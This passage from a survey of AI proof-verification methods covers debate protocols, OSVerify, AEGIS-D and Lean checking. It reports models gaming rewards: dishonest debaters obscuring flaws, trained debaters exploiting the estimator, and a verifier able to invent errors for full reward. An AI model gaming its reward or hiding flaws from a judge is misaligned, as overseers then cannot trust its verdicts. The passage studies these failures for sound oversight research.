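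More recent versions of peer revision make agents address the disagreement itself. Under the standard instruction in *When Debate Helps* (2026), an agent compares the other solutions with its own and revises if needed. In the paper's main experiments, the agent must instead write a note on the most important agreement or disagreement affecting correctness before answering. If the final vote is tied, a judge model names the decisive evidence and picks an answer.

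Jiang, Shahout and colleagues (2026), including Du, go further in *SVR-MAD*. They use signals from before the debate to estimate which agents are right, update that estimate as answers survive or fail challenges from peers, and route messages towards the agents whose answers survive. They report using up to 61% fewer tokens than the most accurate competing debate method, with equal or better accuracy. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) arranges the agents' reasoning as a tree and compares the evidence at particular branches, so that a correct minority can win. In *Debate4MATH*, Zhang and Xiong had agents debate before a judge how much individual steps contributed to a solution, and built a training set of 46,000 reasoning steps from the results. These methods bring peer revision closer to adversarial debate, since an answer gains weight by surviving criticism or by having better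 evidence at the point of dispute.

### Settling a long argument at one step

Adversarial debate is meant to let a judge settle a dispute over an argument too long for the judge to check by checking a single step. Suppose a proof has ten parts, each with ten lemmas of ten steps. The objector picks an allegedly faulty part, then a lemma in that part, then a step in that lemma. The judge reads only that step, out of 1,000. The proof fails if the step is wrong; otherwise the objection fails.

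Debate with cross-examination, a protocol from 2024, works similarly. As Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe it in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, one debater reports a long computation step by step, and the opponent may dispute any step. The judge then checks only that step. The amount of checking depends on how strongly small errors can affect the outcome and does not grow with the length of the computation.

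All this assumes that the objector can find the faulty step. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument that is hard for its opponent to refute. The opponent may be sure that the argument contains an error but be unable to locate it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that avoids the problem for a limited class of claims. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her opponent, Bob, can defeat her by showing that her conclusion depends too heavily on single sub-claims, or he can pick one sub-claim for further debate. The process repeats on the chosen sub-claim until a human judges the last one directly.

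Their example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice asserts that 66 of them do. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 assertions are wrong. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one, and ten such checks would catch her about 95% of the time. If Alice instead asserts that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her, her claim can fail because of a single false assertion, which a random check would find only one time in 50. The protocol forbids her from relying on such a narrow margin.

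The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, measures this dependence. If every decomposition has a sensitivity of at most ρ and the debate goes d levels deep, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Repeating the debate some multiple of ρᵈ times makes detection very likely. Checking every sub-claim would take about qᵈ checks, where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. With a two-thirds majority, ρ is about 4 however large q is, so debate can take far less work when q is large. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats the judge as a black box that only answers questions can do substantially better.

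An ordinary proof is a bad case for this theory. Every step has to hold, so one false step among 50 invalidates the proof, and a random pick finds it one time in 50. By the definition of sensitivity, ρ then equals q, and the theorem no longer guarantees less work than checking every step. But a language model that reads a proof doesn't pick steps at random, and if it can locate the error, a single check still settles the dispute. For proofs, debate therefore depends on the objector's skill at finding errors, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

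The theory also assumes that the human is right about the last sub-claim and that everyone accepts how the sub-claims combine to support the conclusion. Holland and colleagues show that even when the verdict is correct, many different arguments can win the same debate, and a debater can choose among them to influence what else the judge believes.

Training models to debate can also fail. *When Debate Fails* tested prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol in which one model breaks a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. Although the rewards followed the theory, the models didn't learn to argue truthfully. They exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that carried no information. Screening systems mostly use existing models without training them to debate, so neither this failure nor the theorems about ideal debaters apply to them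 directly.

### Objections that carry their own evidence

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) presents a protocol for comparing models on mathematics that people can no longer grade as a whole. The protocol relies on small, checkable objections, and an answer counts as correct if no other model can prove a specific fault in it.

An objection must come with a witness, meaning evidence that a judge can check from a short excerpt of the answer. The protocol allows three complaints:

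- The answer is incorrect. The witness might be a counterexample to a lemma or an algebraic mistake.
- The question is ill-posed. The witness might be two readings of the question that lead to different answers.
- The answer is too obscure to check. The witness identifies the missing step or the undefined symbol.

The complaint of obscurity is useful for screening proofs because it lets a verifier report a serious gap without showing that the missing statement is false. B's final objection in the illustration above would be a complaint of this kind.

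Each question goes through two stages. In the first, one model writes and answers the question, and every other model may object to either the question or the answer. One upheld objection is enough to drop the question. In the second, another model answers the surviving question, and the model that wrote the question either accepts the answer or objects to it.

The two sides may debate an objection for up to five turns each. A panel of models that had no part in the dispute then votes on whether to uphold the objection. A unanimous vote is final, and a split vote goes to human adjudicators, who see the objection, its witness and the debate. Humans therefore review only the disputes that divide the panel, and they never see an error that the whole panel misses.

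The first stage resembles a veto vote because one model can eliminate a question, but here its objection must first hold up under scrutiny. Other researchers have built entire screening methods around checking reported errors in this way.

The study used 352 questions and eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to much stronger ones such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Marro and colleagues fitted two scores to the results, one for how well a model answers and one for how hard its questions are. The chance that an answer survives is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the answerer's strength minus the question's difficulty. The scores were stable under resampling and correlated with outside measures of ability. The ranking also stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human adjudicators.

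These results support using the protocol to rank models. They don't provide a false-acceptance rate, because the protocol defines a correct answer as one that survives the objections raised under the protocol. Measuring that rate would require answers that experts had separately judged valid or invalid.

### The AEGIS-D protocol

Sun, Xu and colleagues report such a test of the AEGIS-D system in *When Wrong Answers Look Right*. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same study in an appendix to *VeRA*, a paper on automatically generating new benchmark problems. Both groups need a filter that lets through very few wrong answers, because the damage from a wrong answer in a benchmark or training set is hard to trace.

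The system receives a competition problem and a candidate answer, without the reference answer. It then works as follows.

1. Five agents, each with a different role, analyse the candidate independently.
2. Each agent gives one of three assessments: the evidence supports the answer, refutes it, or is insufficient to decide.
3. The agents exchange structured arguments for up to five rounds. An agent may not ignore a claim that contradicts its own position and has to answer it.
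4. The system accepts the candidate only if at least three agents positively support it.

The last rule, which Sun and colleagues call assessment gating, can reject an answer even when no agent has found an error. Suppose two agents support an answer and the other three find the evidence insufficient. A veto vote would accept the answer, but AEGIS-D rejects it. A verifier that can only choose between "correct" and "incorrect" has no way to report that it is unsure, and the earlier evidence suggests that many models accept the proof in such cases.

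The test used 195 candidate answers to 58 problems at the level of the IMO, the USA Mathematical Olympiad or the undergraduate Putnam competition. The published averages imply that 58 of the candidates were valid and 137 were invalid. The percentages in brackets and the last three rows of the table follow from those counts.

| Average per run | Single judge | AEGIS-D |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 24.7 (18%) | 3.0 (2%) |
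| False rejections | 27.7 (48%) | 21.0 (36%) |
| Precision | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 88% |
| Readings per valid claim found | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| The same at a base rate of 5% | 7.6 | 1.7 |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the voting threshold alone cannot achieve. But the single judge was a weak baseline. It rejected almost half of the valid answers, and its accuracy of 73% is barely above the 70% that rejecting every candidate would score. AEGIS-D still rejected more than a third of the valid answers, far above the 5% ceiling on false rejection that Nie and colleagues use. That rate may be acceptable for filtering training data, since more can be generated, but it would make AEGIS-D a bad screen for rare mathematical results.

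The agents also judged final answers, not proofs. An agent can test a final answer by solving the problem another way or trying small cases, without reading a proof. All five agents were GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort and differed only in their roles, although Sun and colleagues call them heterogeneous. The test therefore provides no evidence about debate between different models.

Sun and colleagues ran a two-by-two ablation to find the source of the gain. They tested the system with both gating and different roles, with each alone, and with neither. Part of the fall in false acceptances came from verifying each answer repeatedly, and most of the rest came from the gate and the roles. A designer could have both mechanisms without any debate by giving five separate verifiers different roles, letting each answer "insufficient", and requiring three positive verdicts. Naik and colleagues' panel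 already gained from varied instructions in this way.

### What a comparison at equal cost would need

AEGIS-D used up to 25 calls on each candidate and the baseline used one, so comparing them cannot show that the debate itself added anything. The single judge accepted 52% of valid answers and 18% of invalid ones. If 25 separate calls had those rates and erred independently, accepting candidates with at least ten votes would produce about 1.2 false acceptances and 4.5 false rejections on this test, both fewer than the debate produced. Real calls to one model repeat many of the same errors, so an actual vote would do worse, perhaps much worse.

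A fair comparison would build the system one change at a time, keeping the model, claims and total cost the same throughout.

| Procedure | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|
| One call with a long reasoning budget | (starting point) |
| Many separate calls with one instruction | Repetition |
| Separate calls with five roles | Varied roles |
| The same, with three assessments and the gate | Demanding positive support |
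| Agents revise their assessments over several rounds without seeing one another's | Time to reconsider |
| Agents read and answer one another's arguments | Debate |

Only the last change measures the effect of the exchange itself. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) isolates this effect with two controls. In one, each agent corrects its own work alone for the same three rounds. In the other, random text replaces the messages from peers, to test whether their content matters. Isolated self-correction did better than unguided debate among identical agents. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they were solving problems, not judging someone else's solutions.

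A comparison between debate and separate calls has to match total tokens, because a debate call is longer than a separate one. Suppose a problem and candidate take up 1,000 tokens, each agent writes 300 tokens per round, and every agent rereads the whole transcript. Over five rounds, five agents read 100,000 tokens. Twenty-five separate calls would read only 25,000, so about 100 separate calls would match the debate's input. A debate that often ends early uses fewer tokens, which is a reason to report the average as well as the maximum.

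The researchers would also have to choose each vote's threshold using claims outside the test, then compare false acceptances at the same false-rejection rate. They would need a larger test, too, with around a thousand invalid claims to distinguish reliably between accepting 2% and 4% of them if the two procedures are tested on separate samples. Running both on the same claims would reduce that number, but 137 invalid answers to 58 problems are probably still too few.

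### A prover questioned by a verifier

Sedoc and colleagues (May 2026) report costs alongside accuracy for a two-participant debate they call prover-verifier deliberation. The prover picks an answer, states in one sentence why it is right, and supports it with three to five sub-claims and a short argument. The verifier may accept, reject, or challenge the sub-claim it finds most suspicious. After a challenge, the prover must justify that sub-claim and may change its answer. If the verifier hasn't reached a verdict after twelve turns, the attempt counts as a rejection.

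The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it under questioning. The verifier sees only what the prover writes for it, not the prover's private reasoning.

The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answers in every row of the following table. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was the verifier in the second and third rows.

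| Method | Answers reported with confidence | Share of those that were right | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet plays both roles in one call | 63% | 83.9% | 1 |
| Sonnet questioned by Haiku | 77% | 84.2% | about 3 |
| The same, with at least one challenge required | 65% | 89.9% | about 6 |
| Eight separate answers, all the same | 72% | 91.5% | 8 |
| Peer debate, three agents all agreeing | 95% | 85.7% | 9 |

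The unanimous vote did better than the stricter form of questioning on both measures, but used about two more calls. Sedoc and colleagues emphasise that questioning uses fewer calls, which is a fair point for the three-call version, but that version reported many more wrong answers. Peer debate produced agreement on almost every question, so agreement was little help in deciding which answers to trust. However, three agents agree more easily than eight, even without talking to each other.

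Better evidence for questioning comes from the cases where the methods disagreed. All eight separate answers were the same on 142 questions, and 12 of those unanimous answers were wrong. Of these 12, 8 did not pass the stricter questioning, but neither did 27 of the 130 that were right. Requiring both a unanimous vote and a successful defence therefore raised the share of right answers from 91.5% to 96.3%, but lost about a fifth of the right ones. A model can evidently give the same wrong answer every time and still find it hard to defend, and more votes from the same model won't remove that kind of error.

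The only mathematics in the study is a group of 89 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. GPT-5.5 was the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro the verifier. Of the 60 answers the system reported with confidence, 46 were right, compared with only 8 of the other 29, so the verdict was clearly informative. Treated as a screen, however, the system accepted 14 of 35 wrong answers, a false-acceptance rate of 40%, and rejected 8 of 54 right ones, or 15%. As with AEGIS-D, the questions required answers, not proofs.

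A weak verifier can make the verdict misleading. When Haiku questioned Sonnet on Humanity's Last Exam, only 15% of the answers reported with confidence were right, compared with 22% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims in areas where it had partial knowledge and accepted the ones it couldn't evaluate. The same pair had worked well on GPQA Diamond, so a pair that succeeds on one set of questions may fail on a harder one. Anyone who wants to save money with a small verifier would first have to test the pair on labelled claims as hard as those it will screen.

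## The case for proposing errors and checking each one

Judging a whole proof involves finding what might be wrong and deciding whether it invalidates the proof. Some researchers argue that a screen should separate these tasks. The first step searches for specific errors, the second checks each one, and the proof fails only if the second step confirms an error. Debate also tests objections, but it relies on a debater to defend the proof. In the two-step method, a model rereads the proof with one alleged error in mind.

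Searching for errors and checking them require different standards, so a verifier that does both at once has to compromise. The search should report anything suspicious, because the screen never checks an error that the search misses. The check should require strong evidence before accepting an objection, because a single mistaken objection can lead the screen to reject a valid proof.

### How OSVerify works

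OSVerify, the system that Nie and colleagues built on this idea, has an error proposer and an error validator. The same model normally does both jobs. OSVerify screens a proof in four steps.

1. The model cuts the proof into two consecutive parts, then cuts each part again. It stops at a set depth or when a part is too small to divide usefully. At the usual depth of two, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces, including the whole proof.
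2. For each piece, the proposer receives the problem, the full proof and the piece to concentrate on. It lists any errors it finds, quoting the passage and explaining how the error affects the conclusion. It may report that the proof leaves part of the task undone only when it is reading the whole proof, because a fragment always looks incomplete. A program then merges identical proposals.
3. The validator receives the problem, the full proof and one proposed error. It labels the error "not real", "minor" or "substantial". It does this 16 times for each error, and the share of "substantial" labels estimates the probability that the error invalidates the proof.
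4. The proof's rejection score is the highest of these shares, or zero if the proposer found nothing. The screen rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

The proposer might raise three objections to the earlier proof that reversed an inequality in its last step: that it never shows a, b and c to be positive, that it works out only one of the three fractions, and that its last step has the wrong sign. The first objection is invalid because the numbers are positive by assumption, and the second is minor because the other fractions work the same way. If the three objections received 0, 1 and 15 "substantial" labels out of 16, the proof would score 15/16. Averaging them would give only 1/3 because the first two objections would pull the score down.

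This is a veto vote on individual objections rather than whole proofs. A single confirmed objection rejects the proof, so the validator must rarely confirm a mistaken one. On Hard2Verify, the proposer reported 672 errors in 200 proofs, or about 3.4 per proof. If each valid proof attracts three mistaken objections and the validator's errors are independent, the validator can confirm at most about 1.7% of those objections without rejecting more than 5% of valid proofs.

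### Is a named error easier to judge?

In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026), one of OSVerify's developers, compares the system to a human referee who first suspects a step and then checks whether it contains a fatal error. Liu also cites earlier evidence that models that fail to find an error in an argument can often correct it once someone points it out.

Nie and colleagues tested the idea on FirstProof-Eval with GPT-OSS-120B, using 15 votes per decision. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors.

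These figures describe different tasks. In the whole-solution test, the model had to separate invalid solutions from valid ones, as labeled by human experts. In the other test, it had to separate substantial errors from minor or imaginary ones, as labeled by another model, GPT-6 Astra. That test also left out errors the proposer missed, which may be the hardest. The higher figure shows that the validator usually agrees with a stronger model about the errors it receives, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole screen.

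*SnapJudge* (2026) reports a similar measurement with a stronger model and proofs from machine learning papers. GPT-5.6 Sol lists a proof's defects, quoting the faulty passages verbatim, and scores only the worst one for severity. Some of the proofs came from withdrawn conference submissions in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw. The probability that one of these scored higher than a control proof, which reviewers had described as correct, was 0.81 (the AUROC). The paper does not compare this method with ordinary whole-proof verdicts, so the result does not show that scoring the worst defect works better.

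Naming an error also makes it easier for a person to check. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two mathematically trained experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge reported in AI-written proofs, and confirmed 26 of them. In one type of false alarm, the judge compared a proof with a longer human proof and treated the omission of an extra case as an error. A screen for new mathematics has no human proof to compare against, so its false alarms will have other causes.

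### Results with at most 5% false rejection

Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on Hard2Verify, FirstProof-Eval and Putnam100, a set of 108 solutions to problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. All methods used GPT-OSS-120B. A zero means the method could meet the 5% limit only by accepting every solution.

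| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole solution | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| 16 verdicts, any rejection is enough | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 16 verdicts, best threshold | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The second row covers a veto vote, in which a single unchecked objection rejects a solution. With 16 readings of each solution, this vote rejected too many valid solutions to meet the ceiling, except in a few of the random samples of verdicts on Hard2Verify. OSVerify also rejects a solution on a single objection, but only after checking that objection.

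OSVerify left an expert with roughly half as many invalid solutions as the best threshold vote on Putnam100 and Hard2Verify, and about a third fewer on FirstProof-Eval. If 5% of claims were valid, the review-cost formula applied to the Putnam100 results would give about seven readings per valid claim found with OSVerify, compared with thirteen for the vote.

The gain was smaller when voting already worked well. With GPT-5-mini, voting rejected 82.9% of invalid solutions on Hard2Verify and OSVerify rejected 85.7%. On the harder FirstProof-Eval, the same model rejected 42.6% with voting and 60.0% with OSVerify.

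### Training the validator

The last row of the table shows the result of training the validator further while leaving the proposer unchanged. The researchers collected 1,687 proposed errors and labeled each by whether it justified rejecting the proof. They counted every objection to a valid proof as unjustified. For an invalid proof, they gave the untrained validator a reference answer and kept an objection only if the validator judged it substantial in at least three of five readings. During training, the validator no longer saw the reference answer and received a reward when its verdict matched the label.

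Selecting the objections this way matters because an objection can be mistaken even when the proof is invalid. Without this selection, the trained validator's rejection rate under the 5% ceiling fell from 89.6% to 84.8% on Putnam100 and from 62.3% to 60.0% on FirstProof-Eval.

Training helped most when the screen was required to accept every valid proof. Under that requirement, the untrained system had to accept every solution on Putnam100, because its validator had unanimously confirmed an objection to at least one official solution. The trained system rejected 85.8% of invalid solutions without rejecting a valid one. Training did not help on Hard2Verify. Nie and colleagues explain that the untrained validator had already reached the limit set by the errors the proposer found.

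### Equal budgets and other sources of objections

OSVerify makes many more kinds of model call than voting does, so the table above doesn't compare the methods at equal token use. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per proof, half of them for validation. Nie and colleagues therefore also compared the methods with the same limit on input and output tokens. At about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, voting rejected 41.4% of invalid solutions, OSVerify 86.2% and the trained version 94.8%, again with a false rejection rate of at most 5%.

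More votes would probably not have closed this gap, since voting had levelled off well before 64 judgments. But the comparison is somewhat biased towards OSVerify. At each budget, the researchers reported the settings that did best on the test data, and OSVerify had two settings to adjust (the depth of splitting and the number of validation votes), while voting had only the number of judgments. The token counts also exclude training.

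Checking a single paper with OSVerify takes a modest amount of time and model usage. Liu estimates one to five hours and less than a tenth of a weekly subscription quota, though this varies widely with the problem and the model.

The validator can also check objections from other systems. Nie and colleagues applied it to multi-agent debate with GPT-OSS-120B on Hard2Verify. The share of invalid solutions rejected rose from 78.8% to 84.6% with false rejections capped at 5%, and from 71.2% to 80.8% with none allowed. This suggests that debating models can raise sound objections but still give too much weight to bad ones.

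They also applied it to pseudo-formalization, a method that checks a proof in self-contained pieces. This raised the share from 89.6% to 94.4% at the 5% ceiling, compared with 84.7% for OSVerify with its own proposer. On this data set, finding more errors seems to have helped more than training a better validator.

### How far to trust the comparison

Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak verifiers to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. This is sensible because a screen is most useful for mathematics that the model could not have reliably produced itself. But a weak model working on a competition problem may make different mistakes from a strong model working on a research problem. For frontier models, the researchers report case studies on research papers, which do not provide rates of false acceptance or false rejection.

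The test sets are small and contain especially few valid solutions. A 5% ceiling on false rejections allows two among the 50 valid solutions in Putnam100 and only one among the 35 in FirstProof-Eval. On FirstProof-Eval, the threshold must therefore be above the second-highest score among the valid solutions, so one unusual solution can change the result for the whole set. The reported margins of error don't include this risk because they come from resampling the model's judgments of the same solutions.

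Putnam100's valid solutions are official ones written by people, while its invalid solutions were written by language models. A verifier could therefore separate some of them by style, much like the rule about hyphens and triangles in the Open Proof Corpus. About 60% of the validator's training examples also came from Putnam problems, so style may explain part of its large gain there. GPT-5.5 selected the invalid solutions by comparing candidates with the official answers, and human experts then confirmed them. The test therefore omits any invalid solution that GPT-5.5 judged valid.

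Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds in the main table on the same solutions they used for scoring. To address this, they ran a separate test on Putnam100 and set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions. To keep the false rejection rate below 5% with 90% confidence, they allowed at most one rejection among those 100. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid test solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected nothing, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions had received 16 rejections out of 16, so even requiring a unanimous vote would have exceeded the limit.

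This is good evidence that the gain on Putnam100 doesn't come from choosing the threshold after seeing the answers. It also shows how to set a threshold in practice, since the method needs valid proofs but no labelled errors. However, the proofs would have to resemble the claims being screened, and the researchers didn't run this test on research problems.

They were also testing their own method on data they had partly prepared. They assembled FirstProof-Eval, corrected five labels in Hard2Verify, and wrote a separate marking policy for each data set. The policy for FirstProof-Eval treats a gap as minor if the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it. Using the same policies for all the methods makes the comparison fairer, but a different policy could change the results, so an independent replication would help.

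The most serious weakness is that OSVerify cannot reject a proof for an error its proposer never proposes. A proof with no proposed errors scores zero and passes at every threshold, however many times the validator runs, whereas AEGIS-D rejects an answer unless enough agents support it. Splitting the proof helps the proposer find more errors, but most of the gain came by a depth of two. A flawed proof can also be rejected for the wrong reason, if the proposer misses the real error and the validator confirms an imaginary one. This is counted as a success in the tables, although the expert who receives the report would not consider it one.

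### Rewarding a verifier for reporting real errors

A model can learn to give correct verdicts without learning to give correct reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in training. Its verifier writes an analysis of a proof and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The verifier's reward is one minus the difference between this score and an expert's. If the expert gives 0, the verifier can invent an error, give 0 as well and receive the full reward.

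Their remedy is meta-verification, in which a second model checks the analysis. Experts rated the verifier's analyses according to whether the errors were real and justified the score, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier on these ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating:

reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × quality of the analysis.

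The format term is 1 if the reply has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A reply that gives the correct score but lists only invented errors now earns nothing, because the quality of its analysis is zero.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier's ratings had also been part of the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are better. New expert ratings would be better evidence that the analyses improved.

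Meta-verification, like OSVerify's validator, cannot catch errors that the analysis misses. The meta-verifier is instructed to judge only the defects that an analysis reports. If the analysis reports none, the meta-verifier must treat it as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious errors. During training, comparison with the expert's score penalises such omissions, but a screen for new proofs has no expert score to use.

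Shao and colleagues also used repeated checking to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. If majority votes upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no reported problem was upheld, the proof was labelled valid. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The researchers report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure.

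OSVerify differs from Shao and colleagues' method mainly in when it uses the second check. Shao and colleagues used the check to train the verifier and label data, then relied on votes over ordinary analyses in their evaluations. OSVerify runs it on every proposed error in every proof it screens. This takes more computation, but it can remove a mistaken objection before a valid proof is rejected.

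### Checking self-contained pieces

A verifier that sees only one piece of a proof may lack information it needs to check that piece. Suppose the piece says, "Since n is odd, n² − 1 is divisible by 8." The inference is correct, but if the proof has shown only that n is prime, the step fails for n = 2. A verifier that accepts the assumption will pass this flawed proof, but rejecting every assumption it cannot trace would make it reject valid proofs too.

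OSVerify avoids this by showing the full proof in every call. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) instead rewrites the proof so that each piece, called a module, carries its own context. Each module contains its premises, its conclusion and an argument from one to the other, all in ordinary language. A module may use the conclusions of others, but these dependencies can't be circular.

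1. A model translates the proof into modules. Another call can compare the translation with the original and correct any differences.
2. A model checks each module separately, assuming that the results it cites are correct.
3. A calibrator collects the reported errors and decides which ones matter under the chosen marking standard.
4. The whole procedure can run several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

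One of their examples is a flawed solution to a 2024 IMO problem. The solution first shows that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. This error is easy to overlook in a long proof, but the module puts the earlier result next to the argument that misuses it.

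The format also limits the length of each call's input. If every premise list, conclusion and argument has at most L characters and assumptions pass down through at most D levels, the input is at most about L(L + D + 1) characters, regardless of the number of modules. This should help because models tend to perform worse on longer inputs. The bound assumes that the proof can be faithfully translated into short modules, which may be doubtful for a difficult proof.

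Barkallah and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify by having it judge each original step separately, once with the full solution in view and once with only the problem and that step. Without the surrounding solution, the model missed more wrong steps and raised a larger share of false alarms. Even with the full solution in view, judging steps separately missed more errors than one ordinary call, though it raised fewer false alarms. It took six runs, or about 56 calls per proof, to find as many wrong steps as the ordinary call. OSVerify may have a similar weakness, because its proposer also concentrates on parts of a proof, although it reads the whole proof as well.

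The same experiments independently support checking objections. When the researchers told the calibrator to accept every reported error without checking it, the system did worse than an ordinary verifier. The calibrator normally also re-grades every step and looks for missed errors, so this test does not isolate the benefit of checking the reported errors.

On Hard2Verify, the full method with eight runs found about 90% of the wrong steps, similar to an ordinary verifier, but flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. The advantage was clearer on research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to check 16 solutions from the second First Proof batch. Referees had identified 24 errors in these solutions, and one run of the method found 66% of them, compared with 54% for an ordinary verifier. About three quarters of each method's objections matched one of the referees', as judged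 by a model. Only three of the solutions were correct, so the test gives little evidence of how often either method rejects correct solutions.

They also built a set of 100 research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. Even after eight runs, both their method and the ordinary verifier missed about 40% of these errors.

Translation is risky because a model that rewrites a flawed proof may repair it without marking the change. The instructions forbid repairs, and a separate check looks for claims that the translation has strengthened or weakened. In the tests, this check improved the results only slightly, but it matters more if the translator tends to fill gaps, as GPT-OSS-120B does.

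A verifier may need context that is not in the proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which tests a step-by-step verifier on 21 proofs, reports that models often mistake a field's unstated conventions for errors. Showing the verifier the whole proof or splitting the proof into modules will not prevent these false rejections unless someone also tells the verifier what those conventions are.

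## The case for formal proof and expert reading

All the methods described so far end with a language model's opinion. Some mathematicians and computer scientists accept such opinions as evidence about a proof but not as certification, however many models agree. Sedoc and colleagues' results support this caution. Eight runs of one model agreed on 142 answers, and 12 of those answers were wrong. The critics disagree with one another about what would certify a proof, and in particular about how much a formal proof is worth if nobody understands it.

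### What the critics want

In September 2026, Henry Cohn warned that people who release unverified AI solutions shift substantial work onto other mathematicians. His warning is about who does the checking, and it leaves open what kind of check would be enough.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, sees checking as one of five stages: solving the problem, verifying the solution, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and making the result part of the standard theory of its field. He accepts that a formal proof makes correctness independent of the author's reputation or diligence. But he considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. As a rule of thumb, he would publish a result only if its authors can show that they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert talk on it.

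Tao suggests that journals could use AI to flag submissions with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent exposition, much as they now check for plagiarism. This would save expert attention, but he doesn't believe it could replace human referees.

In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, generalising and using it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply that argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. They write that a machine-checked proof gives its reader a single bit of information, verified or not verified. Tao worries about proofs that nobody has digested, but DeMillo and Lipton go much further and hold that an unreadable machine proof doesn't function as a proof at all.

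The American Mathematical Society accepts all reasonable abstracts for short talks at its meetings. As a test, they propose that an AI company pick one theorem and send someone to explain it there, defend its definitions and answer the audience's questions. They don't want to ban formal proofs, but they think whoever produces a result has to show that it deserves attention.

Both proposals screen claims by requiring a person to vouch for each one. They would limit the volume of AI-generated mathematics, because few people can give such a talk. They would also reject a large share of valid proofs, since any proof that nobody has learned to explain would fail. The critics would probably accept that loss, because they value understanding more than a long list of true statements.

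### What a computer check settles

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement B must be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, A and "if A, then B". Checking such a list requires no judgment. In practice, mathematicians leave out most of the steps, and Nesterov knows of none who has tried to submit an article written strictly in this form.

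Lean makes this kind of checking practical. A Lean proof is computer code, and a small program called the kernel checks it. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains, a proof that passes without unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checker is wrong.

The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around Lean and Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, declared full confidence in the proof after checking four conditions.

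1. The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw file.

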